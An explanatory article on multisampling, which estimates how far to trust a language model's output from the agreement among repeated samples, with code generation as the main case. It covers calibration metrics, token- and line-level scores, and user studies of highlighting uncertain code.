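# Agreement among repeated samples as a sign of what a language model knows, with code as the main case

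## How models produce different outputs, and how a confidence score is judged

Multisampling estimates how far to trust a language model's output by giving the model the same prompt several times and using the agreement among the outputs as a confidence score. If nine answers out of ten name the same city, or a line of code turns up in every version of a program, that answer or line gets a high score, while one that appears only once gets a low score. The method needs no access to the model's internals and no reference answer, so it also works on commercial systems that return only text. The name comes from research on code, where *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) used the method to mark the tokens and lines of a program that a developer would probably have to change.

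One of the outputs is usually the main output, the program or answer that the user sees and whose reliability is in question. The rest are comparison samples, which the model generates only for comparison. Code is convenient to study because running a program against tests shows fairly clearly whether it works, while a paragraph of biography needs a human fact-checker.

### Why one prompt gives different programs

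A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, often three or four characters long; in code it may be a bracket, an operator or part of a variable name. At each step the model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A rule picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the step repeats, a loop that Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, set out in their lecture notes. The probability of a whole output *s* given a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

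$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

People hope that samples can reveal knowledge because of the shape of these distributions. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Lionel Messi is a". Messi appears often in the training text, so "footballer" gets a high probability and "carpenter" a tiny one. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, and whichever one the model produces is probably wrong for the John Smith in question. Repeated samples therefore agree on Messi's profession but not on Smith's.

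The decoding algorithm, the rule that picks each token, determines whether repeated runs of the same prompt can produce different outputs. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same output every time. That suits a sum with one right answer better than it suits open-ended writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration (2019)* showed that methods that search for the most likely text tend to produce bland or incoherent prose, or get stuck in loops. Sampling instead draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Many of the least probable tokens are poor choices, so most systems exclude them. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which the 2019 paper introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9.

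Temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. Before they become probabilities, the model's preferences are raw numbers called logits, one per token. As *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models (2023)* describes, temperature enters at the point of conversion. With logits $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ and temperature $t$, token *i* gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/t}}$$

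A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the more likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. As *t* approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which is what "temperature 0" means.

One task in Gros and Devanbu's data asks for a function that rotates the digits of a number, with special treatment if the shift is greater than the number of digits. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote `>=` where the task calls for `>`, and that one token made the program wrong. Suppose (these figures are invented) that the model had given `>=` a probability of 0.7 and `>` a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding would write `>=` every time, so the user would have no hint that `>` was a close alternative. Drawing several samples at a nonzero temperature could reveal it. At temperature 1, about three samples in ten would contain `>`. The split between `>=` and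 `>` would be 74 to 26 at temperature 0.8, and 60 to 40 at temperature 2.

Small chances of deviating also add up over a program. The GPT-4o programs in Gros and Devanbu's data average about 110 tokens. If sampling picked the most probable token 99% of the time at every step, only about a third of programs that long would match the greedy one token for token. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, an early difference can change the rest of the program. For example, a sample that opens with a library call may not need the loop that another sample opens with. Much of this variation has no effect on whether the program works, so any method that treats disagreement as a sign of doubt has to account for it.

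Researchers therefore often generate the main output at or near temperature 0, as the model's best single attempt, and the comparison samples at a higher temperature. Gros and Devanbu drew five comparison samples at temperature 0.8, and Manakul and colleagues drew twenty at temperature 1.

### From committees of classifiers to semantic entropy

Treating disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge is older than language models. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed training several learners on the same data, then training them next on the example they disagree about most. This was meant to teach the learners more per example, since they learn little from examples they already agree on.

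Engelson and Dagan, in *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora*, applied the idea in the 1990s to labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Their committee consisted of variants of one statistical tagger, all consistent with the labelled text so far, and differing most where that text offered few examples. They measured disagreement by vote entropy. If *k* members vote and $V(c)$ of them choose class *c*, then

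$$D = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_c \frac{V(c)}{k}\log\frac{V(c)}{k}$$

The disagreement score is 0 when all members agree and 1 when every member votes differently. A three-to-two split in a committee of five gives 0.42. Training needed 98,000 labelled ambiguous words to reach 92.6% accuracy when it used every example, but only 18,000 to 25,000 when it used examples chosen by disagreement.

Disagreement among samples from a language model may not mean what disagreement in a committee meant. The members of a committee are different models, which differ by construction where the data are thin, whereas the samples all come from one model and vary only through the random draw. Multisampling measures the spread of probabilities inside a single model, which Engelson and Dagan deliberately left out of their measure for taggers. Researchers switched to sampling one model largely to save money. In *Semantic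 Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) expected a real ensemble to do better than one model sampled repeatedly, but training several large models is often prohibitively expensive.

The first large success with samples from a single language model came from using them to improve answers, and a measure of confidence was a by-product. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their reasoning on a problem up to forty times and took a majority vote over the final answers. In one problem, a cyclist stops 20 miles into a 60-mile trip and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding on PaLM-540B, a Google model, gave 40, while two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics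 problems, voting raised that model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested using low agreement as a warning. Weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to that solution, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1% with weighting, 74.4% without), because those probabilities were nearly the same for all the solutions. Counting answers therefore showed differences that the probabilities of single solutions mostly did not. But counting requires answers that can be matched, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

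Manakul and colleagues applied the idea to free text. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand, and found inaccuracies in 73% of them. They scored each sentence by how well the comparison samples supported it. In the best version, another model, ChatGPT, judged whether each sample supported the sentence. Averaged over each passage, these scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human labels, compared with 0.58 for the best measure based on GPT-3's token probabilities. A much cruder version, which scored each sentence by its rarest word across the samples, reached 0.65. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, refines this kind of counting by pooling words with very similar meanings. In the same year as Manakul's study, *R-U-SURE? (2023)* applied the comparison of samples to code suggestions. It treats each sample as a guess at the program the user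 wanted, and marks regions of the suggestion as unsure where doing so would be useful on balance across those guesses.

Word counts are misleading when two outputs say the same thing differently. Kuhn and colleagues addressed this with semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning, adds up the probability in each group, and computes the entropy over the groups. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of France. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the three answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, ordinary entropy is still 0.94, although 90% of the probability is on Paris. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers the entropy to 0.33. The same problem arises with programs, because two programs can be written differently and behave the same way.

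Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested the method on a large scale in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and a main answer at temperature 0.1, which they marked right or wrong. They grouped answers together when GPT-3.5 judged that each implied the other. The test covered five sets of questions, from trivia and biomedicine to arithmetic word problems, and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They withheld the background passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them.

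Farquhar and colleagues judged each confidence score by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that another random draw would have changed them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C (correct) one time and KRAS G12D the next. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not help with errors a model makes consistently.

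The models in the *Nature* paper were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all several generations old, and its ranking of methods has not held everywhere. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral 7B and two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon 3 7B, on question answering. It scored methods by how well each chose which answers to reject, on a scale where random rejection gets 0 and perfect rejection gets 1. For the Llama model, semantic entropy got 0.397 and perplexity got 0.532. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a single output were on average, so it needs no extra samples. It also beat semantic entropy on the other two models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) found that the order of the methods changes a good deal from one dataset to another. The *Nature* paper did establish that, for the models of its day, arbitrary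 answers made up a large share of the mistakes.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be judged on two separate properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct items above incorrect ones, regardless of its scale. Calibration is how closely the score matches the share of items that are correct. With a well-calibrated score, about 70% of the items scored at 70% are correct.

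Whether a score must give accurate probabilities or only rank lines by risk depends on how it is used. The ranking is enough for a developer who has half an hour and wants to read the riskiest lines first, but deciding whether a line is worth reading at all requires a probability. If missing an error is five times as bad as having to do a check, checking is worthwhile wherever the chance of an error is above 20%. A score on the wrong scale will lead the developer to check far too many lines or too few.

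AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in a dataset would leave it unchanged but would make calibrated scores too low.

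The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes account of both properties. It is the mean squared difference between each predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, but how low is low depends on how common the event is. In a place where it rains on 95% of days, a forecaster who announces a 95% chance of rain every morning gets a Brier score of 0.0475 without ever looking at the sky. The sensible comparison is with that lazy forecaster. Always predicting the base rate *p* gives a score of

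$$B_{\text{ref}} = p(1-p)$$

and the Brier skill score is the share of this reference error that a method removes:

$$\text{BSS} = \frac{B_{\text{ref}} - B}{B_{\text{ref}}}$$

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who always quotes the base rate has a skill of 0. A negative skill means that the predictions are worse than quoting the base rate.

If 20% of the lines in a set of programs need editing, the reference score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and a method with a Brier score of 0.14 has a skill score of (0.16 − 0.14) / 0.16 = 0.125. Skill scores for hard predictions are usually this small; Gros and Devanbu cite 0.05 as the level that forecasters in other fields conventionally regard as desirable. If only 2% of the lines needed editing, the reference score would be 0.0196, and the same Brier score would give a skill score of about −6.

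Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. It sorts the predictions into bins, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. In each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the average prediction, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and the observed frequency, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

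An invented example compares the four measures. Of 300 lines of code, 60 need editing, and three methods each predict the chance that a line needs editing.

| Method | Brier score | Skill | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20% for every line | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: 90% for the 60 lines that need editing, 80% for the other 240 | 0.514 | −2.21 | 0.66 | 1 |
| C: 40% for 100 lines, of which 40 need editing; 10% for 200 lines, of which 20 do | 0.14 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.71 |

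Method A has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Method B has perfect discrimination, because it gives every bad line a higher chance of needing an edit than every good one, but its calibration is terrible, because it gives 240 good lines an 80% chance of needing an edit. Method C, which has the skill of 0.125 worked out above, is the kind of method one might hope for in practice.

ECE does not distinguish A from C because its formula does not reward a method for separating one line from another. All of A's predictions fall into one bin, where the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 20%, so the gap is zero. Gros and Devanbu call this bucket collapse, and it is the reason to distrust a low ECE reported without a skill score. The Brier score avoids this problem because it compares each prediction with the outcome for that same line.

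Method B is easier to rescue than it looks. Platt scaling passes every raw score *s* through a logistic curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

and picks the two numbers *a* and *b* that best fit a set of labelled examples. With a steep enough slope, B's 80% becomes nearly 0 and its 90% nearly 1, and its skill goes from −2.21 to almost 1. For A the same procedure can do nothing, since a curve turns a single input value into a single output value. As long as the slope is positive, Platt scaling leaves the order of the items alone, so AUROC stays the same. It repairs the scale of a score and adds no information about which lines are bad.

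If a raw score carries hardly any information, the best-fitting curve is almost flat, so every prediction ends up near the base rate and ECE is close to perfect. This happened when Gros and Devanbu used the lowest token probability in each line of GPT-4o's code as the line's confidence. The raw scores had an ECE of 0.29, a skill of −0.34 and an AUROC of 0.61. Platt scaling lowered the ECE to 0.01, which alone would make the method look excellent, but raised the skill only to 0.03. Multisampling on the same lines had a higher ECE after scaling, 0.03, but about four times the skill, 0.13.

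Platt scaling needs labelled data, although multisampling itself does not. The scaling is useful because a line that appears in three out of five comparison samples does not necessarily have a 60% chance of being right. Before scaling, multisampling on GPT-4o's lines had a skill of −0.13, worse than using the base rate for every line. Gros and Devanbu fitted the two scaling parameters on 80% of their examples, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this over five different splits.

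## Agreement in the text: scoring each token and line of a program

A developer can tell from a single score for a whole program that something is wrong, but then has to search the whole program for the fault. Gros and Devanbu wanted localised confidence, a separate score for every token and line, so that a developer could start with the doubtful parts. Their multisampling method compares the text of the outputs without running the programs.

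### How a token gets its score

The model writes the main output at temperature 0 and five comparison samples at temperature 0.8. Python's `difflib` module then compares each sample with the main output, token by token. It finds the longest run of tokens that the two programs share, repeats the search on the text before and after that run, and carries on until nothing more matches. Tokens of the main output that fall inside a matching run have survived in that sample. The confidence of a token *t* is the share of the *K* samples in which it survives:

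$$c(t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\,t \text{ survives in sample } k\,]$$

With five samples, a token can have only six possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A line's confidence is the arithmetic mean of its tokens' scores. Gros and Devanbu also tried comparing the programs line by line, so that a line matched a sample only if the sample contained the whole line, but averaging over tokens gave better calibration.

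Take the `>=` that GPT-4o wrote in the digit-rotation task where the task called for `>`, and suppose (the counts are invented) that it sits in a line of eight tokens. The other seven tokens survive in all five samples, and `>=` survives in three. The operator scores 0.6 and the line scores

$$\frac{7 \times 1 + 0.6}{8} = 0.95$$

A developer who sees the token scores will look at the operator, which needs changing. One who sees only the line scores will probably skip a line at 0.95, because averaging has hidden the doubtful token.

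Using the lowest token score in the line would give 0.6 here. It would also fit the way Gros and Devanbu label lines, since they count a line as wrong if any of its tokens is wrong. They compared several ways of combining the tokens, and the minimum did worse than the mean before Platt scaling, with a skill of −0.28 against 0.03. A long line nearly always contains some token that varies harmlessly, which is probably why the minimum makes too many lines look bad. After scaling, both had a skill of 0.14, and their AUROCs were 0.72 and 0.73. (The main results for GPT-4o's lines, −0.13 raw and 0.13 scaled, are closer to those for a geometric mean than to those for the arithmetic mean that the paper describes. The difference hardly matters once the scores have been scaled.)

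Comparing text treats all differences alike. If the main output calls a variable `digits` and a sample calls it `s`, every occurrence of the name counts as lost, although the two programs do the same thing. Omissions cause the opposite problem, a score that is too high. Suppose all five samples check for an empty input and the main output does not. Every token of the main output may still survive in every sample, so a plain count of surviving tokens would give the program a perfect score despite the missing check.

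### Deciding which tokens were wrong

To test the scores, Gros and Devanbu needed to know which tokens had to change. They collected programs that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, wrote for 1,775 problems from four benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ have short, self-contained functions. LiveCodeBench, which supplied 1,055 of the problems, has harder, contest-style puzzles. RepoCod is the closest to ordinary work because its tasks are functions from popular GitHub projects, along with the projects' own tests.

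A program counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests. GPT-4o solved 46% of the problems and Qwen solved 34%. Results varied widely between benchmarks. For example, GPT-4o solved 85% of HumanEval+ but 24% of RepoCod.

For each program that failed, two stronger models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, tried to repair it while changing as little as possible. They had information that the original model lacked, including the failing tests and, where one existed, a reference solution. Gros and Devanbu kept the repair with the smallest diff among those that passed the tests. If no repair passed, they compared the faulty program with the reference solution. A token counts as wrong if the patch changed it, removed it, or inserted new code immediately before it, so the labels also penalise omissions.

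These labels are a reasonable approximation, though Gros and Devanbu acknowledge that their patches may not be minimal. Two problems affect how to read the results.

LiveCodeBench has no reference solutions, so the study excluded any program that neither model could repair. This removed 401 of GPT-4o's 694 failures on that benchmark. The remaining failures are those that a somewhat better model could fix, and nobody knows whether multisampling would have caught the excluded failures.

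RepoCod has the reverse problem, in that its labels may mark too many tokens as wrong. Of the 149 faulty GPT-4o programs on that benchmark, 84 got their labels from the reference solution. In those programs 64% of the tokens count as wrong, compared with 28% where a model made the patch. A human programmer may have written the function another way, so many of the tokens labeled wrong might have been fine in a different correct program. For these 84 programs, the labels therefore partly measure how much GPT-4o's code differs from one developer's.

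### Results by benchmark

The table gives Gros and Devanbu's multisampling results. "Faulty" is the number of programs with at least one token labelled as wrong, and "raw" and "scaled" are the Brier skill scores before and after Platt scaling. For each separate benchmark, Gros and Devanbu fitted the scaling on labelled examples from that benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Faulty | Lines: raw | Lines: scaled | Lines: AUROC | Tokens: raw | Tokens: scaled | Tokens: AUROC |
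|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all | 546 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 | −0.16 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| HumanEval+ | 24 | −2.55 | 0.01 | 0.59 | −4.66 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| MBPP+ | 80 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.72 | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| LiveCodeBench | 293 | −0.26 | 0.11 | 0.71 | −0.31 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| RepoCod | 149 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, all | 747 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
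| HumanEval+ | 51 | −0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 | −1.53 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| MBPP+ | 105 | −0.27 | 0.03 | 0.63 | −0.34 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| LiveCodeBench | 429 | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| RepoCod | 162 | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

Before scaling, the scores mostly have negative skill, meaning that always predicting the base rate would do better. Line scores have negative skill on every benchmark for both models, and token scores have it in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Scaling makes the skill positive everywhere, and Qwen's line scores then match the overall skill of GPT-4o's, with an ECE of 0.04.

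The worst raw skill score, −4.66 for GPT-4o's tokens on HumanEval+, mostly reflects how rare errors are in that benchmark. Judging by patch sizes, only about 2% of those tokens needed editing, so always predicting the base rate gives a Brier score of only about 0.02. Multisampling's raw Brier score is about 0.13, because even easy functions are written differently from sample to sample and many correct tokens don't recur. On RepoCod, about half of the tokens count as wrong, so predicting the base rate gives 0.25, and multisampling's score of about 0.235 amounts to a skill score of 0.06. The raw predictions therefore had a smaller squared error on HumanEval+ than on RepoCod, despite a far worse skill score.

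The same arithmetic shows why the scaling needs labels from the kind of code being scored. A token that survives in three out of five samples is probably fine in a HumanEval+ function but much less likely to be in a RepoCod one. A team that fitted the curve on textbook exercises and applied it to its own repository would get the wrong probabilities, although the ranking would stay the same.

Scaling raises GPT-4o's line skill on HumanEval+ to only 0.01. But that result is based on 24 faulty programs, so it is weak evidence about short functions in general. MBPP+ also has short functions, and GPT-4o's line skill there is 0.10.

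Averaging token scores over a line may be part of the problem, because it can easily hide a small error, as in the `>=` example. Errors on HumanEval+ tend to be small. When a stronger model patched GPT-4o's programs, it changed an average of 7.5 tokens per program on HumanEval+, compared with 97 on LiveCodeBench. The AUROC on HumanEval+ is higher for tokens (0.68) than for lines (0.59). On RepoCod, where errors are large, lines do slightly better than tokens.

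The best result is the line skill of 0.19 for GPT-4o on RepoCod, higher than the paper's probes or self-reports reached on that benchmark. Gros and Devanbu suggest that this is because the models trained on GitHub code. The result is encouraging because RepoCod has the most realistic tasks, but it is hard to interpret because the labels come from reference solutions. If GPT-4o is far from solving a task, its five samples and the reference solution will all differ from its main output nearly everywhere. Multisampling then scores well by marking most of the program as doubtful, which is correct but does little to help the developer find the fault.

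This concern also applies to the other benchmarks, since Gros and Devanbu pool the lines of right and wrong programs. Suppose that half of the programs are right and that 60% of the lines in the other half need editing. A score that identified the faulty programs perfectly, but could not distinguish their good lines from their bad ones, would give each line a 0% chance of needing an edit in a right program and a 60% chance in a faulty one. The base rate is 30%, so the reference error is 0.21. The score's own error is 0.12, for a skill of 0.43, more than three times the 0.13 that multisampling achieved overall. Multisampling's skill on pooled lines therefore does not show that it can find the bad lines within a bad program.

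Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, separated the two tasks for probes, which read a model's internal activations. Predicting bad lines in a mixture of right and wrong programs was much harder than predicting whether a whole program was right. But among programs already known to be wrong, the three lines ranked riskiest included the point of failure 81% of the time in the best setting. A similar test on multisampling would show how much of its skill lies in locating errors within a program.

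Both models that Gros and Devanbu studied are now old, and neither was quite at the frontier even in 2025. They chose these models partly because of cost and partly because the labels depend on stronger models being able to repair the failures, which is difficult when the model under test is itself among the strongest.

### Choosing what to mark

Once tokens have scores, an editor must still decide which ones to highlight. *R-U-SURE?*, by Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, takes one sample as the suggestion and marks each token Sure or Unsure. It treats each sample as a program the user might have wanted and chooses the marks that would be most useful on average.

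A simple version of the calculation gives each token a payoff. The paper illustrates it with these weights:

| Mark | User keeps the token | User deletes the token |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | +1 | −1 |
| Unsure | +0.7 | −0.3 |

The user double-checks an Unsure token, which wastes some time if the token was right and saves trouble if it was wrong. Suppose that a share *q* of the samples keeps the token. Then the expected payoffs are

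$$U_{\text{Sure}} = q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

$$U_{\text{Unsure}} = 0.7q - 0.3(1-q) = q - 0.3$$

Sure is the better mark when *q* is above 0.7. The `>=` that survived in three samples out of five has a payoff of 0.2 as Sure and 0.3 as Unsure, so it is highlighted. A token that survived in four out of five would not be highlighted. If *q* is below 0.3, both payoffs are negative, so it is better to leave the token out. A variant uses this idea to cut a suggestion short before it becomes too uncertain.

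So in the simplest case the method applies a threshold, set by the weights, to the same count that Gros and Devanbu use. But whether a token is kept or deleted can depend on how the tokens around it are marked. Suppose the suggestion is *a b c* and one sample is *a c b d*. A user who wanted the sample could keep *a* and *b* and delete *c*, or keep *a* and *c* and delete *b*. With every token marked Sure, the payoff is 1 either way. Marking either *b* or *c* as Unsure raises it to 1.7, while marking both raises it only to 1.4. The payoff on another sample may be higher for marking one of the two than the other.

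Trying every combination of marks would take far too long, since a suggestion of 100 tokens has 2<sup>100</sup> of them. Johnson and colleagues instead represent the possible edits for each sample as a graph, find the best marks for each sample separately, and adjust the scores until the best marks are the same for every sample. In their experiments, the score also accounted for inserted code and the program's syntax, so that marks could line up with whole expressions or statements.

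They tested the system on three tasks: marking the regions a user may need to edit, deciding where to end a suggestion, and picking out the useful statements from a longer prediction. The system gave a better trade-off between correct and incorrect predictions than methods based on token probabilities.

R-U-SURE needs no labelled patches, but it assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that intentions turn up among the samples about as often as among real users. The quality of its marks depends on that assumption and on the chosen weights. Gros and Devanbu do not make this assumption, because they check the scores against actual repairs and correct the scale. Their method gives probabilities, so users can choose their own threshold.

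### Whether highlights help programmers

A good score helps little if programmers ignore or misread it. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, ran an experiment with 30 employees of a large technology company. Each participant had up to ten minutes for each of three short Python tasks, starting from a faulty program by Codex, an early OpenAI code model. One program had no highlights, and another had highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given a probability below about 0.69.

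The remaining program had highlights from what the researchers call an edit model. They had asked six other programmers to fix each program beforehand, and highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same number of characters, 205 and 203 across the three tasks, so any difference between them came from their placement.

| | No highlights | Low token probability | Edit model |
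|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlights based on token probability gave no benefit over plain code. Participants worked faster with the edit model's highlights than with the probability highlights. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed look large, but with so few participants they could be due to chance (p = 0.145). The time limit probably hid part of the effect, since 70% of participants ran out of time without highlights or with probability highlights, compared with 44% with the edit model.

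The position of the highlights mattered more than their colour. Without highlights, 53.5% of the tokens that the edit model would have marked remained in the final program, compared with 35.3% when they were highlighted. For the probability highlights, the share fell only from 76.8% to 73.9%. Participants had evidently learned to ignore the probability highlights. One called them noise, and another noticed that they were often on code that was already right.

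The edit model is a best case because it drew on other people's corrections to these same programs, and no such corrections exist for code that a tool has just generated. Even so, participants rated its highlights only about neutral for usefulness, and some complained that they could not tell from a highlight whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line.

In one task, however, the edit model highlighted a stray "0". Deleting it was enough to pass the unit tests, but the program still failed on an edge case the tests did not cover. About as many participants made this mistake with the edit model (three of nine) as without highlights (two of eleven), but those who made it with the edit model submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average compared with 7.5. The groups were tiny, and Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the result only as a hint that people may trust highlights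 too much.

Multisampling probably falls somewhere between the two kinds of highlight in usefulness. It predicts edits much better than token probabilities do. But the probability highlights often fell on new variable names, where a model has many equally good choices, and a comparison of text will flag those names too. The experiment did not include multisampling's highlights, so whether programmers would find them worth reading is still a guess.

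More detail can even make people less careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the argument, some saw each word shaded according to its token probability, and a control group saw no uncertainty display. Shading the words made participants agree with the AI more often. The coarser scores did not, and they lowered participants' confidence in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The result may not carry over to programmers, who can run their code, because laypeople have no similar way to test a medical claim. It is still a reason to test a display on people before assuming that finer scores are better.

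*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) goes further than highlighting by letting a programmer click on a highlighted token, see what else the model might have written there, and read a short explanation of the difference. Highlighting every uncertain token overwhelmed people in early trials, because so many of the choices concerned names or messages. The tool therefore uses a second model to estimate how much each alternative would change the program, and highlights only the few places where the choice matters.

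Eighteen programmers, mostly students, used the tool for tasks in which the model was likely to write insecure code. Their programs had 31% fewer vulnerabilities than those they wrote with an ordinary assistant (an average of 2.67 compared with 3.89). They also spent about twice as long on each suggestion before accepting it (76 seconds instead of 36). The study cannot separate the effects of the highlights, alternatives and explanations, because the tool combines them, but the combination does address the complaint that programmers can't tell what to do from a highlight alone.

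The ordinary assistant in that study could show up to five complete versions of the code, so users could compare samples. Five participants took repetition as a sign of correctness. One thought a pattern they kept seeing was "standard procedure", and another thought it was the only true way to do the task. For storing passwords, the assistant suggested only SHA-256 without a salt. This hash is fast to compute and has no random data mixed in, which makes stolen passwords easier to guess. Every program that participants wrote for that task with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely.

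## Agreement in behaviour: when two programs count as the same answer

Comparing programs as text can mislead in both directions. Harmless differences in style count as disagreement, while a one-character change that ruins the program barely registers. Suppose the task is to count how many marks in a list are at least 50. One sample uses a loop:

```python
def count_passes(marks):
    n = 0
    for m in marks:
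        if m >= 50:
            n += 1
    return n
```

Another uses a list comprehension:

```python
def count_passes(marks):
    return len([m for m in marks if m >= 50])
```

Both programs return the same count for every list of marks, although most of their text differs. Replacing `>=` with `>` in the second program would hardly change its text but would make the count wrong for every list that contains a 50.

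Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Code-MUE*, give a starker example with two functions, one that finds the largest number in a list and one that finds the smallest. The functions' text is nearly identical, and CodeBERT, a model that turns code into vectors meant to capture its meaning, places them in the same tight group, although they do opposite things. HonestCoder, the method in *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (2024), compares samples by their text, syntax trees, data flow and embeddings together. This gives more information than text alone, but none of it comes from running the programs.

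Agreement is easier to check in code than in prose, because a computer can run two programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. But this comparison gives only one score for the whole program. It doesn't show which line causes a disagreement, so a developer who wants to know where to look still needs something like Gros and Devanbu's line scores.

### Behavioural clusters and their entropy

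To sort samples by behaviour, a tool runs every program on the same test inputs and records the outputs in order. Programs with identical records form a behavioural cluster. The tool does not need the correct outputs, because it only compares the programs with one another. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, used such clusters to choose among its candidate programs. *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (2022) used the size of a program's cluster, along with other features, to estimate the chance that the program was correct.

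Suppose a model writes ten programs for the marks task. Seven use `>=`, some with a loop and some with a comprehension. Two use `>`, and one counts the marks below 50 by mistake. If at least one of the test lists contains a 50, the programs fall into clusters of seven, two and one. Semantic entropy for code is the entropy of these shares. With $p_i$ as the share of programs in cluster *i*,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

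If all ten programs behaved the same way, the entropy would be 0. If each behaved differently, it would be ln 10, or 2.30. A comparison that counted every difference in text as a different answer could easily give 2.30, even though seven of the programs behave the same way.

Entropy describes all the model's answers to the task, so it is 0.80 whichever program the user sees. The main output itself can be scored by the share of samples that behave as it does. That share is 0.7 if the main output uses `>=`, 0.2 if it uses `>`, and 0.1 if it counts the marks below 50.

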